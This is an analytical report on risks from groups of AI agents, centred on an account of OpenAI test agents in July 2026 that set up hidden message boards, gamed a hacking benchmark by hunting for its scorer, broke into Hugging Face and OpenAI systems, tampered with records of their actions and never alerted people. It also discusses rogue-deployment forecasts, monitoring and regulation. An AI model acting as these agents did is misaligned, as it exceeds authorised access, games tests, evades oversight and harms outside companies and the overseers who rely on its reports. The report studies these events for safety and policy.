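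- In conflict, the agents want different things and fail to reach an arrangement that would suit them all. Agents that compete for a shared resource may use it up quickly, although each is acting rationally for its owner.
- In collusion, the agents cooperate when other people need them to compete. The pricing agents of two rival shops might each learn that undercutting the other starts a price war, and settle on a high price without exchanging a word.

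The distinction matters because fixing one kind of failure can make another worse. The two invoice agents need a way to talk to each other, but the two pricing agents should not have a private channel. Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make failures more likely, including unequal information, network effects and selection pressure, which favours agents that win, regardless of how they do it.

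### Twenty reasonable creditors

A group of agents can do harm even when every agent in it follows an acceptable rule. In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer owes £10,000 to each of twenty suppliers, £200,000 in all. It has £60,000 in the bank, and at the end of the month its customers will pay it £200,000 for orders it is about to finish.

Every supplier's invoice agent has the same instructions: give a customer with a good record until the end of the month to pay, but demand immediate payment if another supplier does. A sensible credit manager might write that rule. The agents can all see a register of payment demands.

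One supplier's agent misreads a date and demands payment. The other nineteen agents see the demand and do the same. The manufacturer pays the first six suppliers, runs out of cash and closes with its orders unfinished. The other fourteen suppliers lose £140,000 between them, and the manufacturer's staff lose their jobs. If all the agents had waited, the manufacturer would have paid every supplier in full.

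With n immediate demands, the suppliers' total loss is

£0 if n is 6 or less, and £140,000 if n is 7 or more.

So a test of one agent, or even of six together, would find nothing wrong. Variety in the suppliers' rules would also have helped. If only five of the other nineteen suppliers had used this rule, the manufacturer would have faced six demands in all and survived the mistake.

This is hard to fix by improving one agent. If nineteen agents demand payment and the twentieth waits, its owner loses £10,000 and the manufacturer closes anyway. Human creditors have the same problem, and many countries have insolvency laws that can stop them from all collecting at once.

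### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, was the first large public example of agents dealing with strangers. Only AI agents were supposed to post there, while people watched. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw. Within days, news outlets were reporting on posts in which agents founded a religion or declared hostility to humanity.

In *AI Without a Leash (2 of 3)*, Dasey treats Moltbook as an unplanned laboratory. Stanford researchers had earlier simulated a town with 25 agents, whereas Moltbook had millions, with memory and access to the real internet. Dasey argues that agents that keep interacting will inevitably develop norms and a culture.

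But the site couldn't check whether an AI or a person had written a post. In early February the security company Wiz found the site's database open to outsiders. The database listed about 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or some 88 agents per owner.

The researcher Ning Li then used OpenClaw's timer to estimate how much people had intervened. An agent left alone posts at regular intervals, and a person who prompts it makes those intervals less regular. Li measured the irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An account that posts every four hours scores 0. One that posts several times at six-minute intervals and then stops for most of a day can have the same four-hour average but score about 1.7.

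Li examined six of the most widely spread stories and traced none to a clearly autonomous account. Three came from accounts whose irregular posting times suggested human prompting, and the other three came from accounts that showed mixed patterns or had too few posts to judge. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments Li collected.

This is good evidence that people drove much of Moltbook's most famous material, but it doesn't give an exact share for the whole site. Irregular timing shows that somebody probably prompted an agent, but not what they told it to write. The method can also miss human steering, because an owner can write a fanatical character into an agent's files once and then leave the agent to post on schedule.

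Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents spontaneously form societies. It is better evidence about exposure to risk, since many people let agents with access to their computers read a site full of text from strangers. Zhang and colleagues tested this danger on their replica.

### Ten thousand agents and one equation

In September 2026 OpenAI deliberately used a swarm to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million award. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether a flow that starts out smooth could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that it can. A fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can form a vortex that shrinks and spins ever faster until the equations fail.

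On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained open. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the effort grew from roughly 100 agents to as many as 10,000 at once. The agents had the Navier-Stokes proof after about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

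Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figures for this problem: 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens of output. That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents apparently did a lot of work for each message they sent. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, the tokens would have cost about $6.5 million.

People directed the work throughout. OpenAI's researchers carried promising ideas from one team of agents to another. One researcher, Dan Roberts, compared their role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups" in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). But they can't have followed everything, because a person reading one message a second without sleep would need a month to get through 2.7 million messages.

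Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, sees that as a reason to outlaw large swarms. He thinks people can supervise perhaps fewer than ten agents, and cites the mathematics run as a sign of how big swarms have become. But the run is an awkward example for him, because Lean could check the proof however the agents had found it, so the researchers didn't have to read every message. His argument is much stronger for work without such a check, or where agents can do damage along the way, as a large group of agents that exchanged messages did in the July attack.

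It is also unclear how much the swarm contributed. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes swarms as a way of managing prompts. Long runs clutter an agent's prompt, so programmers divide the job among many agents with shorter prompts, though he qualified this view for the July attack. In October OpenAI published hundreds more mathematical results. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from one agent that received one prompt. Those problems may have been easier, but a single agent was enough for much of this work.

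The affair also supplied some evidence for Hanson, since leads are hard to keep when competitors can respond as fast as OpenAI did. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and made a breakthrough on 15 August. By its own account, OpenAI started a rival effort because of a rumour and finished it within three weeks of their breakthrough. It says that it did not see their work, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

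### Do aligned agents make an aligned group?

In November 2026 Ben Bariach, a researcher at Oxford, and Harry Law of the Cosmos Institute published *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* in the magazine Noema. They use "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that aligning each agent separately does not make predictable. They argue that we should expect such swarms because agents that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group, and because no real environment will contain only aligned agents.

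Bariach and Law open with a story about a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten carry on and bring home the catch. If a fifth of the restrained captains gave in after each such trip, only 46 would still be turning back after three. Bariach and Law think agents are in a worse position than the captains, because people at least have reputations, fines and courts to encourage restraint. They still consider aligning individual models essential, but want equal effort to go into the conditions under which agents meet.

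The story illustrates only their second reason, since ten of the boats behaved badly from the start. Experiments give some support to the first. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on twelve tasks that involved advising businesses or building software. The teams met business goals better but followed their ethical instructions less well. Agents that received a small piece of the job overlooked the ethical limits on the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) finds that pressure to agree with the majority can push a group into a position that its members reject when asked alone. In some runs, a few stubborn agents changed the group's opinion, and the change lasted after the researchers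 removed those agents.

The best reply is that these agents weren't properly aligned to begin with. A person who behaves well alone but joins in when a crowd starts looting already had a flaw, which being alone concealed. *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us*, a forum post from before the Noema essay, argues that each of the July attackers cared more about its goal than about obeying the law or avoiding damage, so no group dynamic is needed to explain what they did. Another post, *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, offers the hypothesis that the agents' message board encouraged them to see themselves as members of a swarm.

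The reply also fits the experiments. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which shares Bariach and Law's conclusion, concedes that none of the studies it reviews established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. In the conformity study, an agent counts as aligned if it keeps to its default opinion, which it could do without having good values. An agent that drops its ethical instructions when given a narrower task has arguably failed as an individual.

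But if "aligned" means that an agent will behave well in every possible group, the reply is true by definition, and testing agents one at a time can't show that any of them meets the standard. The reply also doesn't fit the case of the twenty creditors well. Even an agent that cared about the manufacturer and all the other suppliers would not know whether the other nineteen would wait, and could not commit them to waiting. A rule that froze all the debts for a month would commit them, which better values could not do.

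Good rules might make up for some bad agents. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) points out that human institutions don't rely on everyone having good character. They separate duties, restrict who sees what and have people check one another's work. Software can enforce such restrictions on agents directly. Checking works only if the checkers don't share the faults they are looking for, and copies of one model usually have the same faults.

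## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested a new research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

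OpenAI hadn't planned a swarm, and for weeks most people outside the company didn't realise there had been one. The attack therefore tested not only what AI could do but also people's ideas of what form a dangerous AI would take.

### How the public account changed

On 16 July Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported a break-in that "an autonomous AI agent system" had carried out from start to finish. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI yet knew whose system it was. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI staff found evidence that the intruders were the company's own agents, and OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

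Early accounts mostly described one AI. Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, refers to a single model in its headline but to more than one in the text. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* described an AI that escaped its test environment to look for the answer key. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that a model had "left notes" for the future. Fortune (2026) quoted someone asking whether the "top-level agent" had known about the hacking, or whether its subagents had drifted from its values.

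The assumption behind that question is that a person starts one agent and the agent starts helpers. This was a sensible guess, because many commercial coding agents work this way. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) covered a 23-page report from Hugging Face and a short update from OpenAI. OpenAI gave more details at a security conference in early August.

The full scale became public on 26 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an investigation by Ryan Greenblatt, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. The agents had started separately, on many different tasks. No top-level agent was directing them, and no person had put them in touch.

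Some OpenAI staff had seen parts of this much earlier. Agents in training had been leaving one another messages since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the internal service that carried the messages. OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood how significant the communication was. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again.

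### How the group organised itself

The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages, and by 13 July the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. Messages that shared information or ideas outnumbered those about coordination by about ten to one.

About ten hours after the first post, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget (the amount of computing it could use before its run ended) introduced itself. The first agent handed over its notes, and the newcomer became the main coordinator. It wrote in its reasoning that it should delegate and "not own everything". It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and its share fell from near 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators took over. Its influence was wider than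 that share because agents often passed on part of the work it gave them. In a random sample of 30 agents, Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra found nine whose assignments traced back to it.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. They marked a message HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal, and an "owner" decided who could use a shared resource. In one case a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case an agent gave the others about forty seconds to veto a risky plan, got no reply and went ahead.

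Some customs spread by copying, but agents also invented the same thing separately. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox, which nobody used. Five hours later another agent found the main list too long and had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Other agents then copied the second agent. Separate inventions are less surprising because about 95% of the agents ran on the same research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

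### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent that tried them, and only the other agents would benefit. The main coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent agreed, then asked for two more hours to work on its own task. Another agent replied that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds. The reluctant agent seems to have given in, though the investigators couldn't confirm that it went through with the experiment.

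How much altruism this required depends on what the volunteer had to lose. Suppose an agent has a chance s of passing its own task and the experiment has a chance r of ruining its run. Suppose also that the result would raise the chances of n other agents by g each. An agent that cares about each of the others w times as much as about itself should volunteer if

w × n × g > r × s.

Suppose r is one half, n is 300 and g is a tenth of a percentage point (all invented numbers). An agent with a 60% chance of passing should then volunteer only if it cares about the others at least as much as about itself, while one with a 2% chance should volunteer even if it cares about them only a thirtieth as much.

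Many of the volunteers believed that they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer in the wrong way. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed. The agent that had invented one series of these experiments withdrew when its turn came, because it judged the risk to its task too high. Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ajeya Cotra*, that the agents' altruism "was not absolute", and that they would take a loss for a big benefit to the others but not for a small one.

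The July agents behaved only partly as Omohundro had led people to expect. They sought access and computing resources they hadn't been given, as his chess machine would, but unlike the machine, some of them accepted the end of their own run, which they called "permadeath". The survival of any one copy matters much less if hundreds of others are working towards the same result.

### Joining the attack, and declining

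On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way into part of Hugging Face's systems. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%, though some took part only briefly. Within hours, the discovery had changed what hundreds of other agents did, much as the "disputed" trick spread among the invoice agents.

Some agents refused to take part in at least some of the attack. One called it malicious and stayed out. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its unauthorized access. A third asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to request a private dataset, and another agent vetoed the email as manipulation of an outsider. The third agent complied, although the group was breaking into a company at about the same time.

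No agent alerted a person, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some of these reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had no obvious way to do it. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so was about 6 in a million. So either each agent's chance was far below 1% or the agents' choices were closely linked. Both are likely, since nearly all the agents were copies of one model in similar circumstances.

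### Does "swarm" fit?

The word "swarm" fits in the broad sense, since the agents shared information and divided up work. It fits less well in the older sense of ants reacting to their neighbours. The rush to join the attack resembled that behaviour, but the use of coordinators, research projects and rules about ownership did not. The group also differed from patchwork AGI, in which specialised agents supply skills that the others lack, because the OpenAI agents had much the same skills. They differed mainly in their tasks, budgets and what they had already found out.

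The word also doesn't cover memory, which was probably the most important feature of the group's form. OpenAI had meant each agent to do one task and stop, but the board kept an agent's findings after it stopped, so others could continue its work. So as a group, the temporary agents gained a lasting memory, which people usually associate with a persistent agent. The agents made this memory, which OpenAI hadn't chosen to provide, out of a service they needed for ordinary work.

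At about 01:30 on 12 July many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Nobody has explained why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different model found material that was still in the earlier agents' shared memory and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service. Agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems that day.

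### What the agents were after

The attack was mainly an attempt to pass the test. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the flaw they were supposed to use. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would reject a flag obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed.

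Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra had an AI system sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons, and these were among the commonest:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
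| Exploration, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, but the large differences are probably real. Most agents seem to have joined because they thought the attack would help with their own task. Far fewer mentioned orders or loyalty, which makes the attack look less like the work of an army than some retellings suggest.

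Impossible tasks were an important cause. The creators of ExploitGym estimate that in 30 to 40% of the tasks the flaw can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

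(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Cotra told Patel that the investigators had found no particular evidence that the hacking test itself had made the model more likely to commit crimes. She pointed to a biology task in which an agent that lacked a necessary tool had also broken out of its limits. She admitted that the investigators couldn't settle the question, because they would have had to run the model on other kinds of impossible task and OpenAI had shut off access to it.

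The model's training matters too. OpenAI says it trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official messaging tool. In rare cases, agents in training improvised their own channels. In May, for example, an agent that was missing a file left a note asking any agent that had it to upload it. Training then reinforced this habit. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level while the more serious kind rose sharply.

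The agents ran on a persistent model that had practised cooperating before July, and many of them had tasks that no amount of persistence could solve. Training explains only part of what they did. Nobody had rewarded them for organising hundreds of agents over several days or for attacking Hugging Face, so they must have applied general habits to a new situation.

OpenAI also argues that the safeguards in its products would have caught the attack. It had given the agents lighter instructions than its customers' agents get and switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking. In later preliminary experiments, the instructions and scaffold from its products reduced a model's tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym, in some cases more than a hundredfold. If that holds up, it is good evidence that the system around a model can matter as much as the model. It is less reassuring about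 OpenAI itself, which ran a less tested model with weaker safeguards than its products have.

### What the investigators couldn't check

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed in advance on seven questions and a study period ending on 13 July, so they didn't study the later break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, and the investigators say where it removed anything important to their conclusions. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and estimate that these cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

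No person could read that much in six days, so the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to accept the attackers' own view of what they were doing. One described a plainly deceptive act without saying so. The investigators saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

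The basic facts are more reliable than the percentages for motives or the claim that agents hardly ever thought about deceiving people. Hugging Face and OpenAI found the break-in independently, and the number of messages doesn't depend on interpretation. The findings about motives and deception depend much more on the judgement of the analysis agents.

### What Cotra got wrong, and what she expects

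Cotra, who studies how people might lose control of AI, later listed five things she had wrong when she joined the investigation, two of them about form. She had pictured a few agents breaking out separately, one agent with several subagents, or a test designed for groups. She had also read that agents were leaving notes. There were in fact several message boards, but she had taken the notes for a garbled reference to the summaries agents write for themselves when their text gets too long.

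Her other three mistakes were about the agents' behaviour. She had thought they wanted to steal the answers. She hadn't foreseen that they would take risks for one another, or how much effort they would put into tampering with the records of their own actions.

Her conclusion attracted more attention than her mistakes. In a passage that Patel quotes, she wrote that, compared with the reward hacking known six months before, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the interview she said the cheating had grown quickly. A typical case had once been a single agent spending a few minutes altering a test, and METR's most ambitious earlier examples had lasted hours. The July projects lasted days, longer than many of the agents working on them.

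Cotra added an explanation after some readers took this as a forecast of a takeover within six months. She thinks the best agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. She finds it plausible that these rogue agents could then draw in newer models and weaken the systems that monitor them. Meanwhile, the company would hand over more of its work to its models, and governments might come to depend on them too.

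The phrase "50% of the way" has no clear scale, and the rest may be harder. A hidden deployment has to deceive people for months, but Cotra says the July agents barely thought about people. She calls this one of the most comforting facts about the incident, though she thinks that if the agents had focused on human investigators, they could easily have tried to fool them.

Another objection is that OpenAI could have run the test on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. That might well have prevented this attack. The objection is weaker against the forecast, because agents that do a company's research need access to its systems.

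Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) suggests a different kind of limit, because agents must be useful before they can become powerful, and customers won't want agents that decide on their own to hack a company. This may slow sales, but the July agents were part of internal research and had no customers. According to the article, agents may still prove just reliable enough for companies to keep building larger ones.

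Cotra's forecast of what agents will be able to do is credible, since METR had already concluded in the spring that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. There is much less evidence for the later steps. Her forecast will also be hard to score, because agents could have the abilities she predicts without ever causing an incident. A better test than waiting for one would be an exercise in which a company asks its agents to hide a deployment and its staff try to find it.

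### Civilizations, prompt loops or tribes

The writer Venkatesh Rao describes two extreme views in the argument that followed. One is that the agents were an early machine civilization, and the other is that the incident was an ordinary security failure, with a badly isolated test and exposed login details. The two views are compatible, because poor isolation explains how the agents could attack but not why they organised as they did. Which view people choose mostly affects what they expect next.

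Patel chose the first extreme and told the story as the rise and fall of three "civilizations". The first lasted from May to 4 July, the second attacked Hugging Face, and the third broke into OpenAI. The divisions are useful because they show that the trouble returned twice, first after OpenAI had replaced the service that carried the messages, and again after most of the second group had stopped. But the groups weren't connected in the way that "civilizations" suggests. The messages on the first group's board were gone before the second group started, so the second group mainly repeated a habit that the model had learned in training. The third group used a different model and inherited files.

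The essay predicts that smarter agents with the same incentives could manipulate the training of their successors, and that this could continue as AI systems improve one another. Patel had earlier doubted that an AI would go to such lengths to pass a test, that other copies would join in, or that none of them would tell anyone. The July incident was strong evidence against all three doubts.

The essay overstated the danger at OpenAI. Patel wrote that it was possible, though unlikely, that the agents had copied out their own weights. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon replied that the machines the agents took over were separate from those with access to the weights, and Patel added the correction. Some readers disliked describing the agents in human terms, and Patel answered that the worry about successors stands whatever the agents are called. That is true, but the word "civilization"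 also implies lasting aims of its own, and there is little evidence of those.

Newport called the agents "prompt loops", a plainer name for a model and scaffold running in a loop. Like many people in July, he first thought the swarm was one loop with many helpers. On 1 September he added a correction saying that OpenAI had apparently run many hundreds of independent loops. He thought their communication was perhaps to be expected, because OpenAI had tuned the model towards cooperation.

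Newport compares long unsupervised runs to a game of telephone, in which the original goal ends up garbled. He also warns against trusting the agents' written reasoning, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, and a model writing as an AI may borrow phrases from science fiction. These are good reasons for caution about words such as "sacrifice" and "collective", but they don't change what the agents did. Some agents wrote that they would take a fatal risk for the others, then took it and stopped running.

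The goal doesn't seem to have become garbled, either. The agents strayed far from what OpenAI wanted, but 97 of the 100 in the sample gave the same kind of reason for doing so. One of Newport's readers pointed out that describing agents in terms of beliefs and goals gives testable predictions. For example, if the agents hadn't believed there was a strict scorer, they would probably have submitted their flags and stopped.

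Newport would replace such loops with systems in which a person works through a problem in conversation with the model. That would have prevented the attack, but OpenAI couldn't have learned from such systems what the model can do unsupervised, which a developer needs to know before selling agents.

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, thinks "swarm" understates what happened. Members of a swarm react to their neighbours, whereas members of a tribe copy their peers, which creates norms. Tribe members also imitate those with prestige, which creates ideals worth a sacrifice, and preserve old ways, which creates institutions. Morris sees all three behaviours in the July agents' HOLD and VETO messages, risky experiments and system for proving identity. He says they appeared in the same order as in human history, but much faster.

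The tribal account describes the customs better than either of the others, but its order of events doesn't match the record. Before anyone had set up a mailbox, the first agent had passed its work to a successor and others had taken risks for the group. Morris traces the proof of identity to impersonators, but the case in the METR and Redwood report began when an agent confused two names and accidentally posted as another agent. The main coordinator seems to have owed its position more to a large budget and its predecessor's notes than to prestige.

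None of the three writers proposes a test, but their descriptions imply different results:

| Description | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilizations (Patel) | Agents try to pass their aims on to later models | Groups form again but make no attempt to influence training |
| Prompt loops (Newport) | Goals become more garbled as runs get longer | Long unsupervised runs keep to a steady goal |
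| Tribes (Morris) | Customs build up and make later groups stronger | Groups that inherit old messages do no better than new ones |

Researchers could test Morris's prediction fairly cheaply by giving one group of agents an earlier group's messages and starting another group of the same model with an empty board. By Cotra's reading of OpenAI's timeline, the agents that found the old material on 19 July succeeded at something the earlier agents had tried and failed to do. But they ran on a different and probably better model, so they might have succeeded without the messages.

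## What the rules are written for: models, products, agents or groups

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. Many AI rules take effect only when a company sells something or gives customers access to it. Rule writers have to decide whether a rule applies to a model, a product, an agent, a group of agents or a company, and each choice leaves out some risks.

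### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mainly regulates general-purpose AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. An AI system works out from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Under these definitions, GPT-6 Astra is a model, and an invoice agent that runs on it is a system.

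A model's provider has to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The provider must then also test the model, reduce the risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents.

The duties for a system depend mainly on its use. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, and the company using it must assign someone to oversee it.

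These categories suit a tool, because its maker decides what it does, but an agent partly decides that for itself. An agent that chases business customers for payment is probably not high-risk. If it starts offering payment plans to private individuals and works out which of them can afford one, it is assessing their creditworthiness, which is on the high-risk list. But nobody intended it to do this, and the Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intended.

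The Act has no separate category for agents. The Future Society, a think tank, argued in 2025 that the Act still covers them through its duties on models, systems and the companies that use them. The legal scholar Noam Kolt and two co-authors argued in 2026 that a law written before agents were common suits them poorly. The Future Society's reading fits the definitions better, since they allow for AI systems with varying levels of autonomy. But the payment plans show that an agent covered by the Act can still be hard to classify.

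Groups of agents are even harder for rules to cover. If twenty suppliers' agents together bankrupt a manufacturer, each supplier may have met every duty for its own agent, and the group as a whole has no provider.

The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, partly fills this gap because it calls for developers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including its development. The code's requirements for a research model that will never go on sale are less clear.

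Companies' own rules can also focus on models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the EU Act, uses the law's computing thresholds, though its older Preparedness Framework does not. These thresholds measure the computing used to train a model, so the model falls on the same side of them whether it runs one chatbot or ten thousand agents.

### A framework for agents from Singapore

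In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework specifically for agents. It advises organisations to limit in advance what each agent can access and do, keep people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell users enough to use it responsibly. The late-invoice company might let its agent read the ledger but not change it, and have a clerk approve every payment plan.

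This approach suits agents better than the EU's categories because it starts from access and approval. A restriction on changing the ledger works even if nobody foresaw why the agent would try to change it. The framework also recommends testing agents together if they will work together, but an organisation can follow that advice only if it knows they will. OpenAI had meant its agents to work alone, so it would have had no obvious reason to test them together.

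### From testing models to assessing companies

Even a thorough test of a model gives limited information about large numbers of instances. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no serious unauthorised act. The true rate p could still be as high as the solution of

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05,

which is about 0.3%, since at that rate a clean result would still happen one time in twenty. If the developer then starts 10,000 instances inside the company, it could see about thirty serious acts.

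The calculation assumes that the test resembles the later use and that the instances don't influence one another. Both assumptions often fail inside an AI company. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists OpenAI's reasons for controlling research more tightly than released products. Models in research may not have finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes use much larger set-ups than customers do, such as the swarm that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. Models also take huge numbers of actions during training that people don't review individually.

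A test just before release comes too late for anything that happens during development, and a model that the company never releases doesn't get this test.

METR's spring 2026 assessment of possible rogue deployments at four AI companies treated each company as the unit of assessment. An agent's means of starting a rogue deployment depend largely on the model, but its opportunity to do so depends on the company's passwords, monitors and staff. Two companies could therefore run the same model and warrant different assessments. When a METR researcher played a misbehaving AI inside Anthropic, for example, the exercise tested Anthropic's monitors more than it tested Claude.

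This approach comes closest to covering what went wrong in July, but it needs access to private information, and the four companies took part voluntarily. An assessment can also go out of date whenever a company changes its models or permissions. The approach doesn't cover agents that belong to many owners, or a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack without relying on any law about AI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. Neither law requires a court to decide whether the attacker was a model, an agent or a swarm.

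The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its models could break into computer networks and often behaved deceptively or destructively to finish a task. It still tested them without the safeguards in its released products, in an environment with flaws they could exploit. The complaint also says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already got out.

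California's theory requires only that OpenAI could have expected a model that was good at hacking to attack outsiders from a badly isolated test. OpenAI could reply that hardly anyone had predicted hundreds of separate agents organising themselves, and even Cotra had not. But such an attack was much easier to predict, and the theory doesn't require OpenAI to have foreseen the message board.

An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, responded that the suit singles out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair complaint about California's choice of defendant, but it doesn't help OpenAI on foreseeability, because a company can prepare for a challenge that the whole industry has identified.

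Davenport mentions that OpenAI's agents had earlier broken into two other sites, both in May: the code-sharing site RubyGems and a German programming site. If OpenAI noticed those break-ins at the time, the July attack was easier to foresee. If it didn't, they support California's other claim, that OpenAI's monitoring was poor.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. California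 also wants any profits from the alleged violations. Its most important request is probably for a court order to change how OpenAI works, since that could affect research before another accident happens.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company then put stronger barriers between risky jobs and the internet and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every run that used tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also reported great cost and delays to its research.

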